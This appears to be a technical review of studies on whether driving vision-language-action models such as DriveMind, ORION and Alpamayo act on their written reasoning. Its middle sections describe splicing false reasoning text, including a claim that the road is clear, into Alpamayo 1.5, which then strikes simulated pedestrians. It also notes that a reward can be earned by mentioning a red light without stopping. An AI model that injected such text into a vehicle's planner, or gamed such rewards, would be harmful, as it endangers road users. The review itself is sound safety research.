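Song and colleagues then trained some models further with GRPO on 1,000 new samples, rewarding accurate positions, accurate velocities and the correct format. The model with reasoning did not improve, scoring 92.25 in open loop and 91.74 in closed loop.

GRPO without prior fine-tuning raised the base model's scores to 77.84 and 84.51. With the motion and navigation data withheld, the model scored only 27.84 and 55.44 and collided in 20.41% of cases. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthened the shortcut. However, the closed-loop score of 55.44 is well above the untrained model's 36.99, so the model did learn something without those data.

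None of these rewards depended on what the reasoning meant, so the researchers added one for the share of important visible objects that the text mentioned. Two models learned to mention more than 70% of these objects on average, but their trajectories remained highly sensitive to false motion data. A model can earn this reward by mentioning a red light even if it doesn't stop.

Applied Intuition's *NoRD* suggests another reason reinforcement learning may fail to help. A weak model trained with GRPO on sparse driving rewards tends to learn from easy samples and neglect difficult manoeuvres. A modified version of GRPO reduced this bias, and the resulting model was competitive on NAVSIM and Waymo's benchmark without reasoning labels. This explanation may not apply to DriveMind, where the rewards vary with every small change in distance.

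### Swapping the decision and the images

The blind model shows that a planner can score well on this test without images, but not that a model trained with images ignores them, since that is a different network. Likewise, the model trained without reasoning doesn't show that a model trained with reasoning ignores it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, noting that the study did not change a fixed model's reasoning about a given scene.

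The criticism fits the first version of the paper, but a revised version includes such a test. Song and colleagues replaced the driving decision in the reasoning with one incompatible with the scene. The scores were 92.39 in open loop and 92.17 in closed loop, about 0.2 points below those of the model with reasoning in the table above. The scores also stayed high when they paired the motion data with images from a different scene.

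These tests come closer to showing that the decision and the images have little influence on the trajectory. But trajectories with similar scores can still differ, because the open-loop score tolerates errors of several metres. Measuring the distance between the trajectories before and after the swap would have been more informative.

### Where the attention goes

The researchers also measured how the model distributes its attention while it writes the trajectory. They added up the attention weights on each block of earlier tokens and divided by the total. The results for the GRPO-trained model with reasoning are:

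| Source | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.47% | 2.51% | 1.82% |
| Ego state, history and navigation | 11.52% | 17.93% | 26.97% |
| Reasoning | 17.11% | 21.12% | 19.37% |

Song and colleagues emphasize the final layer, where the motion and navigation data receive the most attention. In the other two layers, the reasoning receives more attention than those data. Even in the final layer, the reasoning receives almost a fifth of the total, a large share for text said to have no effect.

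Attention is weak evidence of what causes the planner's output. A token can receive a large weight without changing the next waypoint, and the images can affect the trajectory indirectly, through the reasoning. The model gives 11.52% of its final-layer attention to the images while writing its reasoning, so that text may carry visual information that the trajectory tokens do not take directly from the images.

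### A probe that changes the car's reported motion

Song and colleagues also designed a test for finished models that requires no further training. It adds a false sideways velocity δ to the velocity in the prompt and leaves the images unchanged. With v for the car's speed, v_y for its sideways velocity, y for the sideways position at the end of the trajectory, and primes for values after the change:

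δ = 0.1 × v

v_y′ = v_y + δ

D = |y′ − y|

If the deviation D is larger than a threshold such as half a lane width, the researchers conclude that the model relies on a shortcut. In the first version of the paper, D was about 8.71 metres for the GRPO-trained model with reasoning and 7.58 metres for Omnidrive, a driving model whose developers had tried to reduce its dependence on ego data.

If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, δ is 1 metre per second, and drifting at that rate would put the car 3 metres off after three seconds. But the prompt also gives the velocity one second earlier. If the probe leaves that unchanged, the car appears to have gained 1 metre per second of sideways speed in one second, as it would at the start of a turn. Continuing that acceleration adds ½ × 1 × 3² = 4.5 metres, for a total of 7.5 metres. The reported deviations are therefore about what a model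 would produce if it simply extended the car's apparent motion.

A model can reasonably use the reported velocity. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes velocity and acceleration as vital starting conditions for a safe and comfortable plan. A model with images from only one moment is also unlikely to notice that the velocity is false. If it trusted the false velocity and drifted 3 metres in a 3.5-metre lane, it would fail, because the half-lane threshold is 1.75 metres.

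However, a driver who believed the car was drifting sideways would steer back into the lane, which is visible in the images. A trajectory that ends more than 8 metres to the side would usually leave the lane and perhaps the road. The probe seems to have found a real fault, but D alone can't distinguish it from a sensible response to the velocity. Checking whether the new trajectory leaves the road would distinguish the two better.

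Without any driving training, GPT-4o deviated by 2.55 metres. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that larger commercial models have the same disconnect. But the deviation is smaller than the 3 metres that drift alone would produce at 10 metres per second, so it may only show that GPT-4o made reasonable use of the velocity in the prompt.

A second version of the probe mirrors the car's past path by changing every past position (x, y) to (x, −y), but keeps the current state the same. In the published sample, the position three seconds ago would change from (−10.39, 1.22) to (−10.39, −1.22). Both models consistently reversed the direction of their planned manoeuvre, but the reasoning often still supported the original direction. For example, an explanation for turning left could precede a trajectory that turned right.

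The mirrored path is also false information, but here the model's trajectory contradicts its reasoning. If the trajectory had depended mainly on the reasoning, it would have continued to turn left. The paper doesn't report how often the reasoning and trajectory disagreed.

### Was the test hard enough to show a benefit?

The open-loop score is nearly pass or fail for each scenario. At the three-second horizon, a trajectory counts as a miss only if it is more than 6 metres from the recorded one at some point. A scenario can contain up to 30% misses and have an average displacement error of up to 8 metres without failing.

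In the published sample, the human driver follows a gentle left curve at about 3.7 metres per second. A model that continued straight at the current speed would finish 2.6 metres from the driver's position and pass every threshold. If a human driver braked at 1.3 metres per second squared and the model did not brake, the model would finish 5.85 metres too far forward, which still would not count as a miss.

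The ADE was 0.33 metres with reasoning and 0.32 for the blind model, so the thresholds don't mask a large average difference. But as on nuScenes, an average can mask a benefit in the few moments when the car has to do something new.

The closed-loop test should penalize extrapolation more. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) warns that even simulated driving can reward a model that needs no perception, such as one that always slows down, so it recommends testing models without images as a control. Song and colleagues ran this control, but the blind model's score of 92.54 suggests that their simulation was too easy.

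Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used nuPlan's standard simulations, which last 15 seconds and also have a non-reactive version. They tested a small network that planned from the car's motion alone, and then gave it the centre line of the route as well:

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, non-reactive |
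|---|---|---|
| Current motion only | 69 | 50 |
| Current and past motion | 72 | 34 |
| Current and past motion, plus centre line | 86 | 50 |
| Replay of the human drive | 100 | 94 |

These planners did far worse in closed loop because their small errors accumulated until the car left the road. The DriveMind model without images had only a target point instead of a full centre line, but it scored almost as high as the replayed human drive. Song and colleagues report closed-loop results at one, two and three seconds but do not say how long each simulation ran. If the simulations were much shorter than 15 seconds, errors had little time to build up, which would explain the high score.

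Cheng and colleagues found the same contrast with a planner that also received maps and the positions of other road users. Adding past motion to the current state raised its open-loop score from 88.45 to 90.28 but lowered its non-reactive closed-loop score from 83.32 to 61.02. In DriveMind, past motion improved both scores, so its test appears to reward the ego-history shortcut that the standard simulation penalizes.

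Cheng and colleagues also reduced the dependence on ego state by randomly hiding the car's speed, acceleration and steering during training. This raised the score with non-reactive traffic from 83.19 to 86.48, and with reactive traffic from 74.79 to 80.59. Training DriveMind's models this way and testing them for 15 seconds would show more clearly whether reasoning helps when they can rely less on ego state.

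The evaluation is also limited in situations such as merging, because other vehicles do not react to what the planner does. DriveMind therefore shows that reasoning added nothing measurable where recent motion was enough to plan well, but it provides little evidence about scenes where recent motion is misleading.

### Which other systems the result covers

The main experiments used models with about seven billion parameters that write waypoints as text and receive the vehicle's recent motion in the prompt. GPT-Driver and EMMA also write waypoints as text and receive recent motion, so the hypothesis is plausible for them, although nobody has run these tests on either. Li, Tian and colleagues also found in *Drive-R1* that vision-language models learn to rely on history when they plan, and can score well without understanding the images.

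Results from existing models are more mixed. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed or scrambled the images given to Impromptu-VLA, a three-billion-parameter model. Some changes had little effect on its driving, while others strongly affected safety, and the pattern differed between open-loop and closed-loop tests. Agreement on recorded drives therefore doesn't show that a model can drive without its cameras.

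Alpamayo 1.5 is larger than the DriveMind models and, unlike them, receives images from several moments and went through reinforcement learning. These differences might weaken the shortcut, but in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) still found that the model depended strongly on ego history. Across 120 recorded clips, removing the history changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and replacing the reasoning changed it even less than blanking the cameras. Steering depended relatively more on the images.

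Speed is real information, so this comparison alone doesn't prove a fault. Cercola and colleagues therefore placed stationary obstacles in the car's lane in CARLA. The planned trajectory ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of samples. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's visual features whether an obstacle was there, so the network had the information, but it affected the trajectory too little. When the obstacle was 8 metres away, most trajectories braked, but too late.

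A further test turned a stopped vehicle from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so the test does not isolate the effect of the text, but the trajectory clearly did not follow the new decision to stop.

The problem persisted when the model drove in AlpaSim. With a stationary vehicle placed 40 metres ahead, the car had a frontal collision in about four out of five runs, compared with one in four without the vehicle. The shortcut directly affects safety here, whereas DriveMind's collision rates hardly differed between the models with and without images.

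Even so, the full decoupling hypothesis does not hold for Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu and colleagues found that blanking the cameras moved its trajectories by an average of 3.28 metres, and *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that replacing its reasoning changes how it drives.

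## VLADriveBench: replacing the reasoning while the car drives in simulation

In *VLADriveBench*, published in June 2026, researchers at Uber AV Labs replaced each model's reasoning text, measured how far the planned path moved, and then let the car keep driving with the substituted text. Song and colleagues had measured only how a false driving decision changed their model's scores. The Uber researchers tested ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator.

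### How ORION turns written answers into a path

*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Xiaomi, uses a language model to interpret the scene and a separate planner to generate the path. This division is meant to keep the language model's understanding of the scene while avoiding its weakness with numbers.

A module called QT-Former compresses the camera images into about 500 vectors and adds information from a memory of 16 earlier frames. The language model, Vicuna, has seven billion parameters and answers three questions in turn. It describes the scene, then lists the objects that matter, then states what the car should do and why. Each answer becomes part of the input for the next question. In a fourth round, the language model processes the image vectors together with all three answers and condenses them into one vector, the planning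 token s. With x for the input and c for the answers, the model draws

s from p(s | c, x), and then the trajectory a from p(a | s)

The planner is a variational autoencoder (VAE). It turns s into a probability distribution over compact codes for trajectories, samples a code from it and decodes that code into waypoints. During training, Fu and colleagues bring this distribution closer to one computed from the recorded trajectory.

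ORION's planner receives only s, whereas Alpamayo's decoder can attend to the images directly. But ORION's language model computes s from the images as well as from its answers, so ORION can also plan without using those answers.

On Bench2Drive, ORION had a driving score of 77.74 and succeeded on 54.62% of routes. The best earlier planner with the same inputs scored 63.46 and succeeded on 35.01%. A version of ORION that wrote its waypoints as text scored 42.23, so the separate planner made a large difference.

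Training on driving questions as well as trajectories raised ORION's score from 74.10 to 77.74. As with Poutine, a larger model was shown what the car was about to do and wrote the example answers, and the gain may come from training on them rather than from writing answers while driving. ORION may not have written answers during the benchmark, since models of this kind usually skip written reasoning in closed-loop driving to save time, according to *Orion-Lite* (Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026).

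They also replaced ORION's language model with a network about one seventieth of its size that processes no text, and the score rose to 80.6. The small network learned partly by copying ORION's planning tokens, so the language model may have contributed to its training. But a car evidently doesn't need to run a language model to drive this well on Bench2Drive.

### Watching for agreement and splicing in other text

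The Uber researchers first checked whether the driving model's reasoning text agrees with its motion. Three large language models labelled the intention in each text, and the researchers used the majority label. They then converted this intention and the driving model's target speed into sets, each containing one or two of "accelerate", "maintain" and "decelerate". The text and motion agree if the two sets overlap.

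Suppose the car is travelling at 3 metres per second and the text calls for acceleration. A target speed of 3.5 metres per second counts as accelerating, so it agrees with the text. A target of 3.1 also agrees, because it is less than 10% above the current speed and so counts as either maintaining speed or accelerating. The researchers averaged the results over each metre of road so that a long wait at a red light would not dominate.

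The reasoning and the trajectory can agree because the images determine both, so the researchers also tested what happens when the reasoning is replaced. In ORION, they replaced the three answers before the fourth round. In Alpamayo, they replaced the explanation and recomputed the stored keys and values that the trajectory decoder attends to. The images, the ego history and the random numbers used in generation stayed the same.

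The replacement procedure could itself change the trajectory, for example if converting tokens to words and back produced different tokens. As a control, the researchers reinserted the model's own text in the same way, which they call a self-splice. Alpamayo's trajectories were identical. ORION's differed by less than two millimetres three seconds ahead, probably because of rounding on the graphics card. Any larger change must come from the substituted text, but this control doesn't show whether the text's meaning, wording or length is responsible.

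The researchers ran the substitutions on an urban and a suburban road, both empty, so that only the text, and no real obstacle, would change the car's plans. In the open-loop version, the car followed its original plan, and they recorded only how the substituted text would have changed each new plan. In the closed-loop version, the car followed the altered plans, so small effects could build up.

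### ORION: high agreement, but not because of the meaning

ORION looks the most faithful of the three models by observation alone. Its text and motion agreed in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the obstacle. Agreement fell to 13% for Alpamayo 1.5 when a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, and it fell to 40% for R1 when the car was close to a crossing pedestrian.

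The measure is harsh on Alpamayo, however. Both versions slowed early and then crept forward while the action described in their text was still to slow down. Between 2 and 4 metres per second, their target speed was almost always within 10% of the current speed, whatever the text. The controller may be partly responsible. If the target applies to the next tenth of a second, a 10% change at 3 metres per second requires accelerating or braking fairly hard, at 3 metres per second squared.

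ORION's text was also poor. When a pedestrian stood or walked in the lane, it mentioned nonexistent objects in half to almost three quarters of cases. When it mentioned a nearby red light, it named the colour correctly only 54% of the time. In a manual check of 126 outputs, 14.3% contradicted themselves, compared with under 0.2% for Alpamayo.

For the main intervention, the researchers took a text that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it at every step of another run. This shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and text of the same length containing only the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres.

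They then repeated the tests on the urban road, with nine runs in open loop and three in closed loop:

| Inserted text | Change in planned distance over 3 s | Average speed in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text (control) | 0.00 m | 6.45 m/s |
| Text from a moment when ORION braked | −0.43 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m | 5.41 m/s |
| "Depicts", 3 times in each answer | +0.23 m | 8.18 m/s |
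| "Depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m | 3.53 m/s |
| Stop for a pedestrian | +0.19 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Stop at a red light | +0.22 m | 8.18 m/s |
| Accelerate | +0.17 m | 6.35 m/s |

Instructions to stop made the car drive faster. The pedestrian text also described a green traffic light, which might have led the model to continue, but the car also drove faster with the text telling it to stop at a red light. The word "depicts" repeated three times produced the same average speed as the red-light text.

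The text from the braking moment described a clear road with one car 30 metres ahead, and its driving decision was to maintain speed, not brake. Changing the general description of the street and the weather often had an effect, while changing the listed objects or the driving decision often did not.

If ORION saw an empty road, it was right to disregard a pedestrian who wasn't there, but that doesn't explain why the car sped up or why shuffled words slowed it down.

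VLADriveBench calls ORION's reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning a by-product that doesn't cause the action. This is true of what the reasoning says, but the text itself does affect the path. ORION's own words have a small effect of 0.43 metres, about 2% of the distance the car covers in three seconds. With 150 repetitions, the effect reaches almost a fifth of that distance.

### Alpamayo 1.5: instructions to stop slow the car

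Alpamayo's explanations are single sentences, so the substitutes were too. One, for example, was "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane." The researchers ran seven trials on the urban road and five on the suburban one:

| Inserted text | Change in planned distance over 2 s, urban | Same, suburban | Change in distance travelled after 5.9 s, urban |
|---|---|---|---|
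| Alpamayo 1.5's own text (control) | 0.00 m | 0.00 m | −0.6 m |
| Accelerate because the road is clear | +0.08 m | +0.23 m | +0.2 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −0.33 m | −14.9 m |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.39 m | −0.33 m | −20.1 m |

The last column shows results from closed-loop driving. With the text about a stationary car, the result was 17.1 to 23.0 metres lower than the baseline (95% confidence interval). The changes for the control and the acceleration text could both be due to chance.

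The gap caused by the stationary-car text was 2.1 metres after two seconds, 10.2 after four and 20.1 after 5.9. The car slowed gently, since steady braking at 1.2 metres per second squared would produce about the same gaps. The gap after two seconds is five times the change in a single two-second plan. Each new plan starts from a car that is already slower and whose recent history shows it slowing, which probably strengthens the effect.

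On the suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials when it used its own reasoning, which described speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers inserted the text to accelerate, it completed the route in all four. Although this test was unplanned, reasoning about nonexistent obstacles seems to have kept the car from finishing.

Alpamayo 1.5 slowed when the text called for stopping and planned a longer path when it called for acceleration, which is good evidence that it responds to meaning. However, the comparisons used only whole sentences, not the shuffled and repeated words that were so informative for ORION. They also don't separate the effect of the decision from the effect of the reason given for it. Both braking texts begin with "Stop", and they had similar effects whether the obstacle was a pedestrian or a car, so the model may be responding mainly to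 the instruction to stop.

Alpamayo R1 responded in the same directions as Alpamayo 1.5 but more weakly. The researchers report that its open-loop effects were three to five times smaller. Their tables imply a larger gap for the braking texts, which shortened R1's plans by only 0.04 and 0.07 metres, six to eight times less than they shortened 1.5's plans on the urban road. R1 drove too erratically for a closed-loop comparison.

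The researchers attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. The version of R1 they tested had only supervised fine-tuning, as Manalu and colleagues note, while NVIDIA also trained 1.5 with reinforcement learning to make its text and actions agree. That explanation is plausible, but other differences between the models could also be responsible. According to NVIDIA, 1.5 has a newer backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, and the Uber researchers mention that it had more training data. Testing one model before and after reinforcement learning would show how much that stage contributed.

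### Telling the model that the road is clear

In the next tests, the researchers put an obstacle on the simulated road and, at every step, gave Alpamayo 1.5 inserted text stating that the road was clear and it should accelerate. With its own reasoning, the model always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the centre of the road in three out of four. When a stopped car occupied the lane, the false text had no effect.

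VLADriveBench concludes that text can override the images when an obstacle is visually marginal, but not when it dominates the view. The contrast between the pedestrian near the kerb and the car is hard to attribute to chance, even with only four runs each. The results for the two pedestrian positions differ by a single run, which is almost no evidence that position matters. Cars and pedestrians also differ in ways other than visibility. For example, the model may have seen many more stopped cars in training than pedestrians standing in the road.

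The false text also lasted longer than many natural mistakes would. The researchers observed that Alpamayo's reasoning can switch between conflicting decisions from one step to the next, so a spontaneous claim that the road is clear might last only a moment. But on the suburban road, natural mistakes lasted long enough to stop the car from finishing.

The model often failed to brake in Cercola and colleagues' CARLA tests, so its perfect record with its own reasoning doesn't show that it brakes reliably. The Uber tests covered few obstacle positions, and speeds never exceeded 8.5 metres per second (about 31 km/h).

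### How much of the effect comes from the simulator

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real camera images, which look different from CARLA's rendered streets. The Uber researchers write that licensing restrictions kept them from testing it on the kind of data it was trained on. They suspect that unfamiliar images weaken the model's vision and give the text more influence than it would have on a real road, so they describe the effect sizes as upper bounds.

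This limit is a reasonable expectation, but it hasn't been measured. R1 was given the same kind of unfamiliar images and responded much less, so the simulator alone can't explain why 1.5 follows its text. But the effect seems to be smaller on real roads. On recorded drives, Manalu and colleagues found that changing the meaning of 1.5's text moved its path at most about a fifth as far as blanking its cameras did, after they subtracted the effect of rewording alone.

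The researchers expect the direction of the effects to hold elsewhere because it reflects how the decoder attends to the text. R1's responses had the same signs, which supports this expectation. However, R1 also has the same design, so that design lets the text influence the driving but doesn't determine how strongly.

Fu and colleagues trained ORION on CARLA data, so its results don't have this problem. But this difference in training complicates the comparison between the models, since the images were familiar to ORION but not to Alpamayo. That familiarity could explain why ORION's text has little influence, but not why shuffled words have as much influence as the original sentences.

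The very small p-values for Alpamayo 1.5 come from repeated runs on each road with different random numbers. They show that the effect is reproducible on those roads, but they are little evidence that it holds on others. The interventions were also measured only by speed or distance along the road, so they didn't test whether the text can change the steering.

### Reasoning that steers also passes on its errors

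The two models illustrate a dilemma for designers. If the reasoning text controls the driving, passengers can read it to learn what the car plans to do, and engineers can correct the driving by correcting the text. But the car can then stop for a speed bump that doesn't exist, or hit a pedestrian because the text wrongly says the road is clear. If the text doesn't control the driving, its errors matter less, but it doesn't explain what the car does.

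The Uber researchers describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness, and count ORION as robust. But ORION's text explains its driving poorly, and the model is robust only to errors in the text's meaning. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a word, and the experiment with "depicts" suggests that this would make ORION slow down sharply for no reason.

How serious the problem is for a model like Alpamayo 1.5 depends on how often its text is wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 explanations the model wrote in AlpaSim. The scenes were reconstructions of real drives, which should look more familiar to the model than CARLA. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, and 43 of those made a claim about the scene that was wrong or unsupported by the images. Explanations for following another vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases,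 but those for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the overall rate of one unreliable explanation in three doesn't describe ordinary driving.

The results also suggest why designers would want the car to follow correct text. Among the 100 reliable explanations, the trajectory was inconsistent with the text in 26 cases. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones. Difficult scenes may have caused both the inconsistency and the danger, so this doesn't prove that following the text would have helped.

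Getting a model to give words the right amount of weight is difficult more generally. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked driving models to plan as if something in the scene were different, such as a green light having turned red. Most either changed their trajectory too much or kept the one they had planned for the original scene.

The Uber researchers suggest catching false statements before they reach the trajectory decoder, or limiting how much the text can affect safety-critical decisions. For example, a designer could let the text make the car more cautious but never let it cancel braking that is warranted by the images alone. The system would need a second plan, made without the text, to identify when such braking is warranted. This rule might have prevented the collisions with pedestrians, but the car would still have been stranded on the suburban road, where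 the invented obstacles made it too cautious.

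## The KAIST counterfactual study: rewriting reasons and removing objects from the images

The Uber researchers could test Alpamayo only on simulated streets that look different from its training data. Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, used recordings of real drives. In one experiment, they rewrote each model's reasoning and left the images unchanged. In another, they removed an object from the images and let the model reason again.

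The KAIST study mainly measures how far the planned path moves. Song and colleagues compared only scores in the text-replacement test they added to the DriveMind paper, which the KAIST study doesn't mention.

The KAIST researchers tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 without retraining them. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of language annotations for nuScenes, and 349 scenes from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's open driving dataset. They ran AutoVLA on both sets of scenes, ORION on DriveLM, and the two Alpamayo models on PhysicalAI-AV.

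The researchers left out three other models that did not suit the method. OmniDrive's planner, for instance, does not receive the reasoning, so the text can't affect how the car drives. The reasoning in the four remaining models could at least influence the trajectory.

### Five edits and a harmless paraphrase

The researchers edited each model's own reasoning in five ways and generated a new trajectory each time:

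| Edit | What happens to the reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The researchers remove it | An empty string |
| Filler | Meaningless characters of the same length take its place | Rows of full stops |
| Swap | A decision from another scene takes its place | "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" becomes "Accelerate to maintain following distance to the lead vehicle" |
| Mistake | A language model rewrites the decision | "Nudge left" for a truck on the right becomes "Nudge right" for a truck on the left |
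| Negation | A fixed template reverses the decision | An instruction to stop for a pedestrian becomes a statement that the path is clear |

Swaps, mistakes and negations all change the decision. None of them changes only the cause, for example from "slow down for the cyclist" to "slow down for the bus", so the text edits can't show whether the stated cause matters.

A decoder may react to new wording even when the meaning stays the same. To allow for this, the researchers also had a language model paraphrase the reasoning in every scene. Let a_self be the trajectory from the model's own text, a_T the trajectory after edit T, and D the average displacement error (ADE) between two trajectories. The effect of the edit is

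d_T = D(a_T, a_self)

Δ_T = d_T − d_paraphrase

ADE here measures the average distance between two plans from the same model, so a large value shows that the plan changed but not whether it improved.

This example uses the study's calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a model's text is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck". A paraphrase moves the model's path by 0.3 metres on average, and the mistake edit moves it by 1.0 metre. The effect of the changed meaning is then 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. If blanking the cameras moves this model's path by 3.5 metres, the changed meaning has 0.7/3.5, or 20%, of that effect.

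The subtraction compares distances and ignores direction. If a paraphrase made the car go half a metre farther and the mistake edit moved it half a metre to the right, as the new text specified, the effect would be zero even though the car had followed the text. A positive effect shows that the meaning made a difference, but the path may have moved in a direction the text didn't mention.

### What moved the path

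The table gives the average effect of each edit in metres, with its share of the camera-blanking effect in brackets. All the text effects are net of the paraphrase:

| Model and data | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 (19%) | 0.393 (17%) | 0.012 (1%) | 0.196 (8%) | 0.016 (1%) | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 (26%) | 0.440 (17%) | 0.112 (4%) | 0.261 (10%) | 0.037 (1%) | 2.58 |
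| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 (7%) | 0.194 (8%) | 0.022 (1%) | −0.018 (−1%) | 0.107 (4%) | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 (7%) | 0.027 (1%) | 0.070 (2%) | 0.483 (15%) | 0.101 (3%) | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 (0%) | 0.098 (3%) | 0.475 (14%) | 0.639 (19%) | 0.600 (18%) | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION react more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. For ORION, the mistake edit moved the path no more than a paraphrase did. AutoVLA shows the same pattern on both datasets.

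Part of this pattern may come from how the edits work. In training, AutoVLA always saw either a rationale or a fixed statement that the scene needed none, so an empty space or a row of full stops could disturb the decoder simply because it is unfamiliar. The edits also differ in how much text they change. The three edits that change the meaning rewrite Alpamayo's whole explanation, but only the part of AutoVLA's that justifies the action. In ORION, they rewrite only the justification that follows the recommended action and leave the recommendation itself in place. If deletion and filler removed all of the text, they changed more of it in AutoVLA and ORION than the edits to meaning did.

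This objection is weaker for ORION, because the Uber researchers replaced all three of its answers and also found that meaning hardly mattered. There is no such second test for AutoVLA, and its rewritten decision appeared alongside an unedited description of the scene, which could also have influenced the path. The low sensitivity to meaning is still evidence against reading AutoVLA's stated decision as the cause of its path.

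Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. All three changes of meaning moved its path 14 to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, while deleting the text moved it no more than rewording it did. Apparently the images and ego history lead the decoder to nearly the same path without the text, and the text matters mainly when it contradicts them. If so, writing the explanation adds little to the plan in an ordinary scene.

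R1 is harder to interpret. The mistake edit moved its path 15% as much as blanking the cameras did, but swaps and negations, which also change the decision, moved it only 2 to 3% as much. If R1 responded to the decision itself, the three edits should have had more similar effects.

### Is a fifth of the camera effect weak?

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and behaviour are weakly coupled, since even the largest change to the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking is a useful common scale, but it gives little indication of how large the effect of a sentence ought to be, because a model without images lacks information about where the road goes and may miss a bend entirely.

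The expected effect depends on the decision. A lane 3.5 metres wide leaves a two-metre-wide car 0.75 metres on each side, so following "nudge right" instead of "nudge left" can move a car that stays in its lane by at most 1.5 metres, less than half the camera-blanking effect. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second follows "stop" instead of "keep your speed" and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, its path over 6.4 seconds differs by 39 metres at the end and by 13.5 metres on average, and that average is about four times the camera-blanking effect.

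An average shift of 0.6 metres is therefore large for a nudge but tiny for a stop. The published averages mix both kinds of decision. If many of the edits changed a stop to a go or the reverse, the decoder's trajectories must have mostly failed to follow the new text.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) set a much stricter standard in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. They call a model mechanistically faithful only if overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" makes it turn right, and it cannot use the images to restore the original path. None of the four models meets this standard. This is partly a sensible design choice, since their planners can also draw on the images when the text is wrong or imprecise.

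### Removing the object that the model named

In the second experiment, the researchers erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the images. They used PhysicalAI-AV because most DriveLM scenes had no single removable object that the model's reasoning would name. They therefore did not test ORION in this experiment.

Software first extracted the object's name from the reasoning. A detector located the object, and a segmentation model outlined it and tracked it through the later frames of every camera that showed it. People then checked and corrected the outlines. An image model called ObjectClear replaced the object with plausible background and erased its shadows, reflections and glare. Five annotators rated ObjectClear's results at 4.61 out of 5 on average, against 3.65 and 3.40 for two alternatives. The researchers discarded scenes in which a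 trace of the object remained, such as the red glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights.

This gave them 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model received the edited images with the original ego history and instructions, and generated new reasoning and a new trajectory.

The new reasoning never described the removed object as present or relevant. Since the ego history was unchanged, this is good evidence that the models' references to objects depend on the images. It is only a modest test of grounding, though, because a model can stop mentioning a removed truck and still describe something else that isn't there, as Alpamayo 1.5 sometimes did in the scenes that Yu and colleagues examined.

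The path did not always match the newly stated manoeuvre. In one published example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right. The two trajectories were almost the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the cases by hand, but they don't report how often this happened or how far the paths moved on average.

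A model can be right to keep the same path when an object is removed from the image. Chembu and colleagues distinguish between active objects, dormant objects and distractors. Removing an active object would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. A dormant object has no effect now but could soon have one, like a pedestrian waiting beside a crossing. A distractor, such as a car parked on the shoulder, is visible but irrelevant. If a model wrongly names a dormant object as its reason, erasing that object should change the text but not the path.

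The same can happen when either of two causes is enough on its own. For example, a car that stops behind a truck at a red light should still stop if the truck is erased. The ego history may also show the car already slowing for the erased object, which gives the model some reason to keep slowing.

The truck example still shows a mismatch between words and actions, because the model planned nearly the same path whether it had written that it would nudge left or right. Chembu and colleagues found a related gap when they compared 13 models. Models that answered more causal questions correctly were not measurably better at predicting trajectories. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance.

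### Does the car go the way the text says?

The third test involved no editing. The researchers took each model's ordinary output, kept the scenes in which the reasoning called for a move to the left or right, and checked on which side the trajectory ended:

| Model and data | Path ended on the stated side | Distance between median "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
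| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not reported |
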